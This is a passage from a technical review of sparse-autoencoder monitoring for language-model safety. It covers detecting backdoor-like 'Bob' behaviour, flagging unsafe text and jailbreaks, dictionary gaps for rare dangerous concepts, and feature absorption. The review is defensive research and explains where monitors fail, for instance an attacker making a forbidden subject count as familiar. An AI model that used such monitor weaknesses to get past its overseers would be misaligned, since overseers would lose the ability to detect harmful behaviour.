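| Squaring | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.964 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.501 | 0.508 | 0.517 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.496 | 0.483 | 0.532 |
| City populations | 0.481 | 0.486 | 0.491 |
| Science questions | 0.455 | 0.393 | 0.365 |
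| Sentiment | 0.454 | 0.432 | 0.541 |
| Average | 0.737 | 0.729 | 0.741 |

The average of about 0.74 combines almost perfect detection on arithmetic with detection no better than guessing on everything else. Using the SAE made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the count of new features and the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations had a correlation of 0.99, so both succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers. Another score on raw activations, which compares the density of points around an example with the density around nearby trusted examples, did slightly better, with an average of 0.762.

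Some of the failures are only weak evidence against the detectors. Llama never learned to answer differently as Bob on the hemisphere, sentence and science tasks, so there was no abnormal behaviour to find. On the city populations task, the correct answer was "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and "false" for all her hard ones, so normal test examples would have looked unfamiliar too.

The sentiment task is the clearest failure. Llama did learn Bob's behaviour there, and the balance of answers changed far less, but the SAE scores were slightly worse than guessing. EleutherAI found that detection depended on how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were, relative to the overall spread, and that no detector did well when the averages were close. Llama showed less separation than Mistral 7B, an older model on which the same methods generally worked better. On city populations,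 the average AUROC across detectors was 0.909 for Mistral and 0.494 for Llama.

The SAE was trained on the base model, before the researchers taught Llama to behave like Bob. If teaching Llama this behavior created new directions in the activations, the SAE may have had no features for them. Those directions would then show up only in the reconstruction error, which neither SAE score measures. An SAE trained on the altered model might do better. But missing features can't be the main explanation for the sentiment result, because raw activations contain everything the SAE leaves out, and the Mahalanobis distance on them reached only 0.541.

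Detection was easier when the detector could also use unlabelled test examples. The best such method averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. An operator could do something similar by storing a month of conversations and searching them together, which might find a recurring fault but can't stop its first instance.

Other methods measured how much each part of the model affected the answer. They were usually worse, but on the sentence task one reached 0.957 on Mistral, where a similar method applied to raw activations reached 0.513. Bob's unusual reasoning may sometimes be easier to detect from which computations affect the answer than from which activations are present. EleutherAI lowered the priority of this line of work after the Llama results.

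### Detecting unsafe text

More recent results are better. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, trained detectors on safe text only and tested them on unsafe text in six language models. Their simpler method works as follows:

1. Run safe text through the model and record its SAE features.
2. Group the safe examples into clusters with similar features.
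3. Keep only the features that fire most often on the safe text, about 1–2% of the dictionary.
4. For new text, find the nearest cluster and add up the differences between the text's strengths on those features and the cluster's averages.

This method's final score leaves out every rare feature and measures only whether common features have unusual strengths for that kind of text, so it doesn't count new features. The second method trains a small adjustment to the SAE for each cluster and uses the reconstruction error as the score.

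| Model | Common features | Reconstruction error | Mahalanobis distance | Probe trained on unsafe text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.843 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.982 |

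The better SAE method beats the Mahalanobis distance on all six models, but by less than 0.03 on four of them. The gain is largest on GPT-oss. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled activations, does better on all six because its training data includes unsafe examples. Chen and colleagues are more concerned with attacks and harms for which nobody has collected examples, and a probe may do worse on those.

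Even with an AUROC of 0.937, choosing a threshold is difficult. If the scores for safe and unsafe prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 5% of safe prompts would catch about 70% of unsafe ones. A threshold that flagged only 1% of safe prompts would catch about 44% of unsafe ones.

Chen and colleagues also found that unsafe text tended to fall into a small number of the safe clusters. They brought performance close to the best possible by adjusting each cluster's score with a small amount of labelled data. This adjustment requires some unsafe examples, so the detector no longer relies on safe text alone.

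To study what makes text unfamiliar, Suresh and colleagues trained a small, 25-million-parameter model on simple children's stories without typing errors, then trained SAEs on its activations. When they put one error in every word of a story, the number of different features that fired rose by nearly 30%. Errors in exam questions also activated more features in Llama 3.1 8B. With errors in 5% of the words, its accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.7% to 51.0%.

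Successful jailbreaks raised the energy score too. A monitor based on this score could therefore flag both an attack and a passenger's careless typing on a phone. An alert about the typing still has some use, because the model is more likely to give that passenger a wrong answer, but it calls for a different response, such as asking the passenger to rephrase the question.

The type of SAE limits which scores can be used. Many SAEs keep a fixed number of features active on each token, so that number can't rise when the input is unfamiliar. Suresh and colleagues avoided these SAEs for that reason. Johnston and colleagues could use one because they counted how many features were new, which can vary even when the total is fixed.

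### Detecting unfamiliar images

Three other studies from 2026 concern image classifiers. All three use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, as reference data and test whether a detector can recognise images from outside those categories. This is a form of out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike the training data.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz et al., 2026) compares an image's features with the average features of the category the classifier chose. The score is the cosine similarity between them, averaged over several layers. Cosine similarity depends on the relative strengths of the features, not on their overall size.

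*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) reports that when a classifier mistakes an unfamiliar plant for a plant pot, the features typical of plant pots still fire, but more weakly and in different proportions from usual. The paper's score takes the features most typical of the chosen category, converts their strengths to shares of the total, and measures how far those shares differ from the category's average.

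The table compares both methods with the best standard detector on each measure. The last two columns show how many unfamiliar images a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

| Study and image model | AUROC, SAE | AUROC, best standard | Accepted, SAE | Accepted, best standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karmacharya and colleagues, ViT | 0.924 | 0.894 | 26.4% | 33.9% |
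| Karmacharya and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 0.896 | 0.893 | 30.5% | 29.3% |
| Oh and colleagues, ViT | 0.873 | 0.876 | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| Oh and colleagues, Swin | 0.860 | 0.884 | 44.0% | 41.4% |

The SAE methods are competitive, but only the first row shows a clear advantage. The two studies used different test images, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Karmacharya and colleagues included handwritten digits and medical scans, which are easy to tell from ordinary photographs. On SSB-Hard, a set of images close to the familiar categories, both methods accepted more than 80% of unfamiliar images on ViT.

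*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) explains why these images are difficult. Images far from the familiar categories largely fail to activate the features typical of the category the classifier chose, whereas similar images activate them much as familiar images do. The paper also reports that two images from the same category share only about 9% of the features active in either. A detector that flagged every new combination would therefore constantly flag ordinary images.

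Shin and Kim take the directions of the 16 most active features for each category, instead of comparing active features. They measure where an image's activation lies along those directions, score how unusual that position is for the category, and add the result to an existing detector's score. This improved detection of similar but unfamiliar images in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven image models. The gain was often small for detectors that already worked well, such as a rise in AUROC from 0.800 to 0.815 on ViT.

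Sixteen random features gave almost no improvement, so the choice of directions matters. But the final score uses only the features' directions, not their strengths on the new image. It also requires fixed categories, which a general language model lacks. The clusters in Chen and colleagues' method play a similar role for text.

The image results suggest that counting new features can miss much of what is unusual about an input, because unfamiliar inputs may mainly weaken or rebalance familiar features. Something similar may happen in text, as with the CC-Delta features that fired less inside a jailbreak.

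### Unfamiliar to the list or to the model

An operator's list reflects the reference data, while the model learned from a much larger body of text. Something can therefore be missing from the list but common in the training text, or on the list but rare in the training text.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features that track what the model itself recognises. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. If a model gave at least two correct facts about an item, they classed it as known, and if every answer was wrong, as unknown. For each SAE feature, they then calculated

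separation = (share of unknown items on which it fires) − (share of known items on which it fires)

and the reverse for known items. They chose the features whose lowest score across the four types of item was highest, so a feature had to work for all four types. They also excluded features that fired on more than 2% of random tokens.

In the smaller model, one feature fires on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same pair separates the film *12 Angry Men* from the invented *20 Angry Men*. The researchers also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features fired more often on these titles, and the known-entity features fired less often.

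These features also affect the answer. When Ferrando and colleagues amplified the unknown-entity feature, the smaller chat model refused to answer almost every question about unknown items and also declined to give LeBron James's birthplace. Amplifying the known-entity feature made it invent a birth date for a made-up player, although it had previously answered that it had no information about the player. The SAEs were trained on the base models, so an SAE trained before fine-tuning can find features that still affect answers afterwards.

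The train company shows how the two kinds of familiarity can come apart:

| | In the reference data | Not in the reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the model | Major railway stations | Well-known nerve agents |
| Unknown to the model | Names of private passengers | An invented film |

Passengers' names appear in almost every conversation, so the unknown-entity feature would already be on the company's list. An alert whenever it fired would be useless for security, although it could warn that the model is about to invent a fact. Nerve agents, by contrast, wouldn't be on the list, but a question about them is dangerous because the model may have learned enough to answer it well. An operator that looked for subjects the model has learned little about could therefore miss that question.

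The same distinction applies to the energy score. Suresh and colleagues calculate how rare a feature is from the data used to train the SAE. For Llama, that data was a large collection of chatbot conversations. A feature for computer code might be common in that collection but never appear in conversations about trains. An operator who wants to enforce a list has to calculate the frequencies from their own reference data.

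### Whether novelty tracks danger

Novelty and danger overlap, but neither implies the other. Typing errors are new but mostly harmless. Llama's behaviour as Bob on the sentiment task was wrong, but the detectors didn't flag it as unusual. A dangerous concept may not activate a new feature if the dictionary has no feature for it.

Chen and colleagues' results are the best evidence that novelty helps to find dangerous text. But the researchers used datasets that test general abilities as well as datasets about safety, so part of the separation may come from differences in subject or style. A stricter test would fit the detector to one kind of safe text, then compare unsafe text with safe text on equally unfamiliar subjects. If both raised the same number of alerts, the detector would be measuring only novelty.

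The problem is worse when dangerous prompts are rare. Suppose a company receives 10,000 prompts, of which one is dangerous and 500 are harmless but unusual. Even a perfect novelty detector would raise 501 alerts, only one of them for the dangerous prompt. Better features or a better score couldn't fix this, because all 501 prompts are in fact unusual. The company would need a second check for danger.

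For a narrow assistant, many of those 500 alerts may be acceptable. A train company loses little if its assistant declines to discuss cookery, so it can treat unfamiliar features as a sign that a request is out of scope, without deciding whether the request is dangerous. The assistant still has to answer passengers who make typing errors or ask about a rare disability, even if their messages activate unfamiliar features. A general assistant can't decline requests just because they are unfamiliar, since it is supposed to handle new subjects.

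An operator could reduce repeated false alarms by adding harmless flagged conversations to the reference data. But an attacker could then send harmless questions about a forbidden subject until its features count as familiar. A person would therefore have to review which features each conversation adds, as well as whether the conversation is harmless.

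## What if a dangerous concept has no feature in the dictionary?

A language model can represent a concept that has no feature in the dictionary. An operator can't put such a concept on the list of permitted features or the list of blocked ones, and the concept adds no new feature for a monitor to count. Every dictionary has these gaps because SAE training minimises average loss, and a feature for a rare concept hardly lowers the average.

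### Why training leaves out rare concepts

The loss function from the first section shows how much a new feature is worth. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length s to the activation whenever it occurs, and no existing feature points in that direction. Without a feature for the concept, the squared error on those tokens is s². With a feature of strength f, whose direction has length 1, the loss on those tokens is (s − f)² + λf. The best strength is s − λ/2, which lowers the loss by (s − λ/2)². If the concept occurs on a share p of all tokens, the average saving is

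saving = p (s − λ/2)²

If λ is 2, a feature for a common concept with a length of 3 that occurs on one token in 1,000 reduces the training loss by an average of 0.004 per token. A feature for a dangerous concept with a length of 11 that occurs on one token in 100 million reduces it by an average of 0.000001. The reduction is 4,000 times larger for the common concept, although the dangerous one changes the activation far more when it occurs. A dictionary has a limited number of features, so most of them will represent concepts that give large average reductions. A concept with a length below λ/2 gets no feature, however common it is.

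In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) warn that this is a poor objective for safety because the rarest features may be the ones that indicate a risk.

### How frequency and dictionary size affect coverage

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues measured these gaps in dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model short prompts ending in the name of a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet described each feature, and a person judged whether any description was specific to the concept. Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

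The researchers then looked for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. Concepts that appeared often in the training text nearly always had a feature, and rare ones usually didn't. The frequency cut-off was similar in all four categories and depended on the number of live features, those that fired at least once on a sample of ten million tokens. A dictionary with N live features had about an even chance of having a feature for a concept that occurred slightly less than once in N tokens.

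| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features | Frequency for an even chance of inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | About 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | About 1 in 3 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | About 1 in 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. The details of making a particular nerve agent could easily occur only once in a billion tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have one for a concept that rare, or nearly three billion features in total if 65% were still dead.

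These results don't show whether the SAE's training data or the model's matters. Templeton and colleagues trained the SAEs on text very similar to Sonnet's own training data, so a concept that was rare for the SAE was also rare for the model. If the SAE's data matters, an operator can fill a gap by training the SAE on more text about the missing subject. If the model represents rare concepts weakly or in some other form, extra SAE training will help less.

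### Why two training runs give different features

Chance also affects which concepts get a feature. SAE training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder patterns and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

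Only 42% of the features were shared between dictionaries trained with different random seeds. The figure was 30% for Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features. Even with nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features had good descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The closest feature in the other dictionary fired on characters inside longer words. So if a safety team can't find a feature for a concept, another SAE of the same size may still have one.

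An operator who retrains the SAE can't reuse a blocklist of feature numbers, because the numbering is arbitrary. Matching features between the old and new SAEs can recover some of the list. If the two share 30% of their features and the blocked features are typical, about six of 20 blocked features would carry over. The operator would have to select features again for the rest, and some of those concepts might no longer have a feature.

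Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap falls as the dictionary grows and rises with longer training. They also found more overlap between SAEs that use the ReLU and sparsity penalty described in the first section than between SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found over 90% overlap with smaller ReLU dictionaries.

The amount of training data matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, the table gives the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's test for a match. BatchTopK SAEs fix the average number of active features per token across a batch.

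| Training tokens | ReLU SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

At 25 to 50 million tokens, the SAEs already preserved the model's text prediction almost as well as the reference did. A good reconstruction score is therefore not evidence that a retrained dictionary still contains the listed features. Ghosh and colleagues also tested unlearning by suppressing features, as a blocklist does, and found that the results varied more with the SAE's configuration than in any other test they ran.

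Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more reassuring account of the differences between seeds. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that each feature reappeared in 75% of the other runs on average, using a looser test that compares only decoder directions. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

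These unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned spelling or punctuation. Removing unstable features harmed reconstruction and text prediction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. But these are averages over ordinary text, and removing a feature for a rare danger would also change them little, so an operator can't dismiss an unstable feature on this evidence.

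Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same region of activation space. The SAEs seem to divide this region along different axes, so a concept with no matching feature in a new run may still be represented by a mixture of other features in that region. Blocking the whole region would block far too much, since its effective dimension is about 60% of the residual stream's.

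Pooling features from several training runs is a more practical remedy. The researchers combined the features of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the most reproducible ones to initialize a new dictionary. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, and its features were more stable. That stability would help keep a blocklist usable after retraining. However, keeping only the most reproducible features could discard a dangerous concept that appeared in just one run. A team building a blocklist might do better to keep the whole pool and accept a larger dictionary.

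### Why a list may not fit the next model

Developers update models more often than they retrain SAEs, and a dictionary trained on one version may describe the next one badly. Chopra (2026) tested this in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, using Google's small chat model Gemma 3 1B and an SAE with about 262,000 features that Google had trained on it. Chopra fine-tuned copies of the model on four separate tasks and ran the same test text through the original and each copy. The table gives the cosine similarity between the original and each copy, where 1 means no change in direction.

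| Further training | Activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The first three tasks used 2,000 training examples each, and tool calling used only 50. So a fairly small update, including one meant to make the model safer, can change which features fire and how strongly. The effect was largest at the late layer.

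The contrast with the activations is smaller than it looks. A similarity of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, which is a substantial change. These SAEs also set a feature to zero when it falls below a learned threshold, so a small shift can switch a feature off. A random disturbance of the same size might do this too, so the fall in similarity doesn't prove that the concepts have changed. But an operator's monitor reads feature strengths, so it would miss a blocked feature that no longer fires, whatever the reason.

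Reconstruction often holds up better after a model update. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a language model that writes by filling in masked tokens. Except at the deepest layer, an SAE trained on the base version worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned version as one trained there. Base-model SAEs have also transferred well to the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. They failed on the first Gemma 2B model, whose weights had changed unusually much between versions. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that the original dictionary "effectively collapses" after standard fine-tuning. Even with a penalty that kept the overall geometry of the representations almost unchanged, the feature overlap was only 0.67.

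After each update, an operator would have to rerun the dangerous test text and check that every blocked feature still fires and still affects the output. An allowlist would need a new pass over the reference data. Some of this work may be avoidable, because *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of features, which a team could inspect first.

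These checks can miss a concept that the model learned during the update, because the old dictionary may have no feature for it. Crosscoders address this by learning one dictionary for both versions of a model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a way to track concepts that shift or emerge during fine-tuning. When a company replaces its model with one of a different size, it may be able to reuse part of its dictionary. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear map with an offset to carry SAE weights from one model's residual stream to another's, which reduces the compute needed for training.

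### Training a dictionary on the missing subject

The most direct way to fill a gap is to train the SAE on text about the missing subject. The medical SAEs by O'Neill and colleagues had features for specific conditions such as infectious mononucleosis and explained more of the variance than Google's general SAEs of the same size. Part of the gain may come from the text's uniform format. The researchers put all the questions and answers into one layout so that the SAE would need fewer features for structure. A hospital's real notes and conversations would be less regular.

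Muhamed and colleagues start with a general SAE and specialise it. For physics, they proceeded as follows:

1. Take a small seed collection on the subject, in this case 9,200 tokens from physics papers.
2. Search a large body of general web text for passages similar to the seed. They collected 13.9 million tokens.
3. Train the general SAE further on those passages.

Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keywords, especially in tests on physics text in a different style. The specialised SAE had features for a larger share of the rare physics tokens than an SAE trained further on general text. Repeated training on the seed collection itself improved results on similar text but worsened them on other physics text.

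They also tried a different loss, which gives more weight to badly reconstructed activations:

tilted loss = (1/t) ln(average of e^(tL))

Here L is the ordinary loss on one activation. When t is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose 99 activations have a loss of 1 and one rare activation has a loss of 5. The average is 1.04, so reducing the rare activation's loss to 1 would lower it by only 0.04. With t at 2, the tilted loss is about 2.7, and the same improvement would lower it by 1.7. Training therefore pushes the autoencoder much harder to represent the rare concept. Muhamed and colleagues report that autoencoders trained with this loss detect more concepts but give less precise control over each one, which makes them better suited to flagging than to clamping.

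In one experiment, researchers removed gender features from a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. Using specialised SAEs instead of general ones raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 12.5%. This is good evidence that specialisation can improve an edit, but weaker evidence about rare dangers, because gender is a common concept in biographies.

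Specialised training suits a blocklist, since a team building one already has to know which danger to block. But the training needs some text about that danger, and collecting detailed weapons material is itself risky.

Large public collections of SAEs let a team look for a missing concept at another layer without training new SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) describes SAEs for every layer and sublayer of five Gemma 3 models, ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. On its *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page, Google lists dictionaries of up to 1 million features for the residual stream of the 4-billion-parameter chat model and generally recommends those with 64,000 or 256,000. If the pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet holds for Gemma, even the largest dictionary would usually lack features for concepts that appear much less than once per million tokens.

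### What each list does with a missing concept

A blocklist lets the concept through, because there is no feature to clamp or to trigger an alert. The team may not notice the gap. A search for a nerve agent that has no feature would probably return features for chemistry, poisons and other weapons, so the list would look complete.

An allowlist can block the concept only if the software drops the reconstruction error and the allowed features can't be combined to rebuild the concept. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a dictionary that has no feature for New York City but could still identify it with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State.

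Suppose a dangerous concept adds (3, 3, 3) to the activation. The concept has no feature of its own, but a feature for industrial chemicals lies along the first axis and a feature for toxicity lies along the second. No feature in the dictionary represents the third axis. Each of the two features has a strength of 3, and the error is (0, 0, 3). The team hasn't blocked either feature because both are useful for harmless questions.

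| List | Error kept | Error dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | (3, 3, 3) | (3, 3, 0) |
| Allowlist with both features | (3, 3, 3) | (3, 3, 0) |
| Allowlist with only industrial chemicals | (3, 0, 3) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Allowlist with neither feature | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 0) |

An allowlist removes the concept completely only if it leaves out both features and the error. The train company's assistant could use such an allowlist. An assistant for a chemical plant would need both features, so its allowlist would do no better than the blocklist. Later layers might not recover the dangerous concept from (3, 3, 0), but the operator would have to test that with prompts about the concept, which requires knowing that the concept exists.

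### Finding concepts and controlling them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts than for acting on concepts already chosen. They point to large tests of detection and steering in which SAEs did worse than simple alternatives. In one test of 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained directly on the activations. Peng and colleagues explain that a classifier using an SAE's reconstruction has less information than one using the original activation. They count Farrell and colleagues' unlearning results as another negative example.

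Some successful uses of SAEs start with a question instead of a known concept. Researchers have used them to find out which concepts predict clicks on news headlines, and which ones a model represents while adding numbers or writing a poem. An incomplete dictionary is less of a problem for this kind of research than for blocking. A researcher who finds features for 60% of the London boroughs has still learned something about the model, but a blocklist that covers 60% of the dangerous concepts leaves the other 40% unblocked.

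By this argument, a blocklist is a poor use of SAEs because it acts on concepts the team has named in advance. Monitoring for unfamiliar features is closer to discovery, since the operator doesn't have to say what the danger will be. Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown when the researcher can't specify it beforehand. But an SAE can reveal such a concept only if the dictionary has a feature for it, so discovery misses the same rare concepts that a blocklist does.

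Peng and colleagues don't rule out SAEs for control. They cite increasingly positive results, including Arad and colleagues' improvements in steering, and say that better methods may make SAEs more competitive. A safety team could also use a dictionary to find dangers it had overlooked, then collect examples of each and train a separate detector on the full activations. That detector could use information that the SAE's features leave out.

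## Does one concept correspond to one feature?

Even in a dictionary with no gaps, features rarely match a safety team's concepts one to one. A concept such as "nerve agents" may be spread across dozens of features, and a single virology feature may activate on both vaccine research and weapons work. Some dangers arise only when several individually harmless features are active together.

### One concept in many features

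When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, one broad feature often becomes several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. One of their examples is base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their 512-feature dictionary had one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every base64 token. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three. One fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on base64 that encodes readable text. The 16,384-feature dictionary had many more.

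The narrower features can also differ in their effects. One feature for "the" in mathematical prose raises the probability of words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one for machine learning raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". One of the dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. So an operator who wants to block a concept has to find all of its features, and their number depends on the size of the dictionary.

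Features can merge as well as split when the dictionary grows. This makes it hard to carry a blocklist over to a larger dictionary, because a new feature may combine a blocked feature with a permitted one.

Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary could summarize a larger one, since its features represent roughly the same concepts less precisely. A blocklist built from a small dictionary's features would need fewer entries, but each entry would block more harmless text.

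### Absorption in a spelling task

After a clean split, the narrower features together still cover the whole concept, whereas with absorption the general feature remains but misses some cases. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied absorption using a task with clear right answers, naming the first letter of a word.

Researchers gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations at the new word. For each probe, they found the SAE feature with the most similar encoder weights and compared how well the two recognised the letter. No SAE did as well as the probes.

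At layer 3, for example, feature 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81. But it didn't fire on "short", although the model could identify the word's first letter. Feature 1085 fired instead, as it did on other forms of the word, such as "SHORT". Feature 1085's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly as feature 6510 does when active, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream.

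Zeroing feature 1085 reduced the model's preference for S far more than zeroing any other feature did. After the researchers removed the part of the feature's direction that matched the probe, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect. So this feature, which anyone would label "short", also gave later layers information about the first letter.

The absorption rate is the number of words on which absorption occurs, divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. The researchers count a word only if all the letter's main features are silent and one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the answer. This excludes cases where several features share the absorbed concept or a main feature still fires weakly, so the true rate is probably higher.

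Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with fewer active features per token. The rate also varied widely between letters, so a dictionary that handles one concept well may handle another less well.

If a "sarin" feature absorbed the general concept of nerve agents in the same way, a blocklist containing only the general feature would not block that concept on the word "sarin". An allowlist could also fail, because an operator who permitted "short" but left out "starts with S" would still let through the information about the first letter.

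The researchers also tried to change the model's answer by setting the true letter's feature to zero and turning on the feature for another letter. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this often worked, but the effect ranged from a complete change for some words to none for others.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose the activation on "short" is d₁ + d₂, where d₁ represents "starts with S" and d₂ represents the rest of the word's meaning. The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1.

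With one feature for each concept, both features have to fire at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. With absorption, the "short" feature takes on the direction d₁ + d₂ and the "starts with S" feature does not fire, but the reconstruction is still perfect. The penalty falls to λ if it depends only on feature strengths, as in the proof by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues. The loss in the first section also includes the length of the direction, so there the penalty falls to √2 λ, or about 1.4λ. Training favours absorption under either loss.

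Absorption can also be partial. In toy experiments, a specific concept appeared with a general one 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The general concept's feature had a strength of 1.00 when that concept appeared alone, but 0.67 when both appeared. When the general concept varied in strength, its feature fell to 0.22 on a typical example of both. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would miss that example, even though the general concept was fully present.

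SAEs that limit the number of active features have no sparsity penalty, but absorption still helps them because it lets another feature be active, which can improve the reconstruction.

### Hedging in small dictionaries

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that choosing a smaller dictionary to avoid absorption causes a different fault, which they call feature hedging. If a dictionary has too few features for two related concepts, one feature can represent a mixture of both.

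In one toy setting, an SAE has a single feature to represent two concepts, A and B. A appears alone on 30% of activations and with B on 10%, while B never appears alone. If the feature points exactly along A, it reconstructs A perfectly but misses B, for an average squared error of 0.10. If it tilts about 17 degrees towards B, the error rises from 0 to 0.08 when A appears alone but falls from 1 to 0.45 when both appear. The average falls to 0.07, so training produces a feature that mixes A and B.

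A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because adding some of B to the feature doesn't make it fire more often. If B usually appears without A, the feature picks up a negative amount of B instead.

The researchers tested for hedging in language models by adding 64 features to trained SAEs and continuing the training. If the old features had included parts of the new features' concepts, the extra training should remove those parts. The researchers measured how far the old features' directions had shifted along the new ones and subtracted the shift expected by chance. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer. It decreased as dictionaries grew, but was still present at 65,536 features, the largest size tested.

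In one case, a single feature added to a sparse autoencoder came to represent stylesheets in web pages. The existing feature that changed most fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to stylesheets. It had apparently been representing part of the stylesheet concept along with its own.

On an allowlist, a hedged feature can let through part of a concept that nobody meant to permit. On a blocklist, clamping it also removes part of a neighbouring concept, which may explain some of the side effects researchers have seen from clamping. A larger dictionary reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption.

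### No dictionary size gives the right units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a dictionary of any size finds the "canonical" units of a model's computation, meaning a set of units that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

They tested completeness with a method called stitching, which moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one:

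1. Find the closest direction in the smaller dictionary for each feature in the larger one.
2. If the cosine similarity is below a threshold, 0.7 for GPT-2, classify the feature as novel and add it to the smaller dictionary.
3. If the similarity is higher, remove the matching features from the smaller dictionary and replace them with their counterparts from the larger one. Adding the new features without removing the old ones would represent the same information twice.

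In a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size. One of them represented the phrase "make sure". Adding these features to the smaller dictionary improved reconstruction on average, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information.

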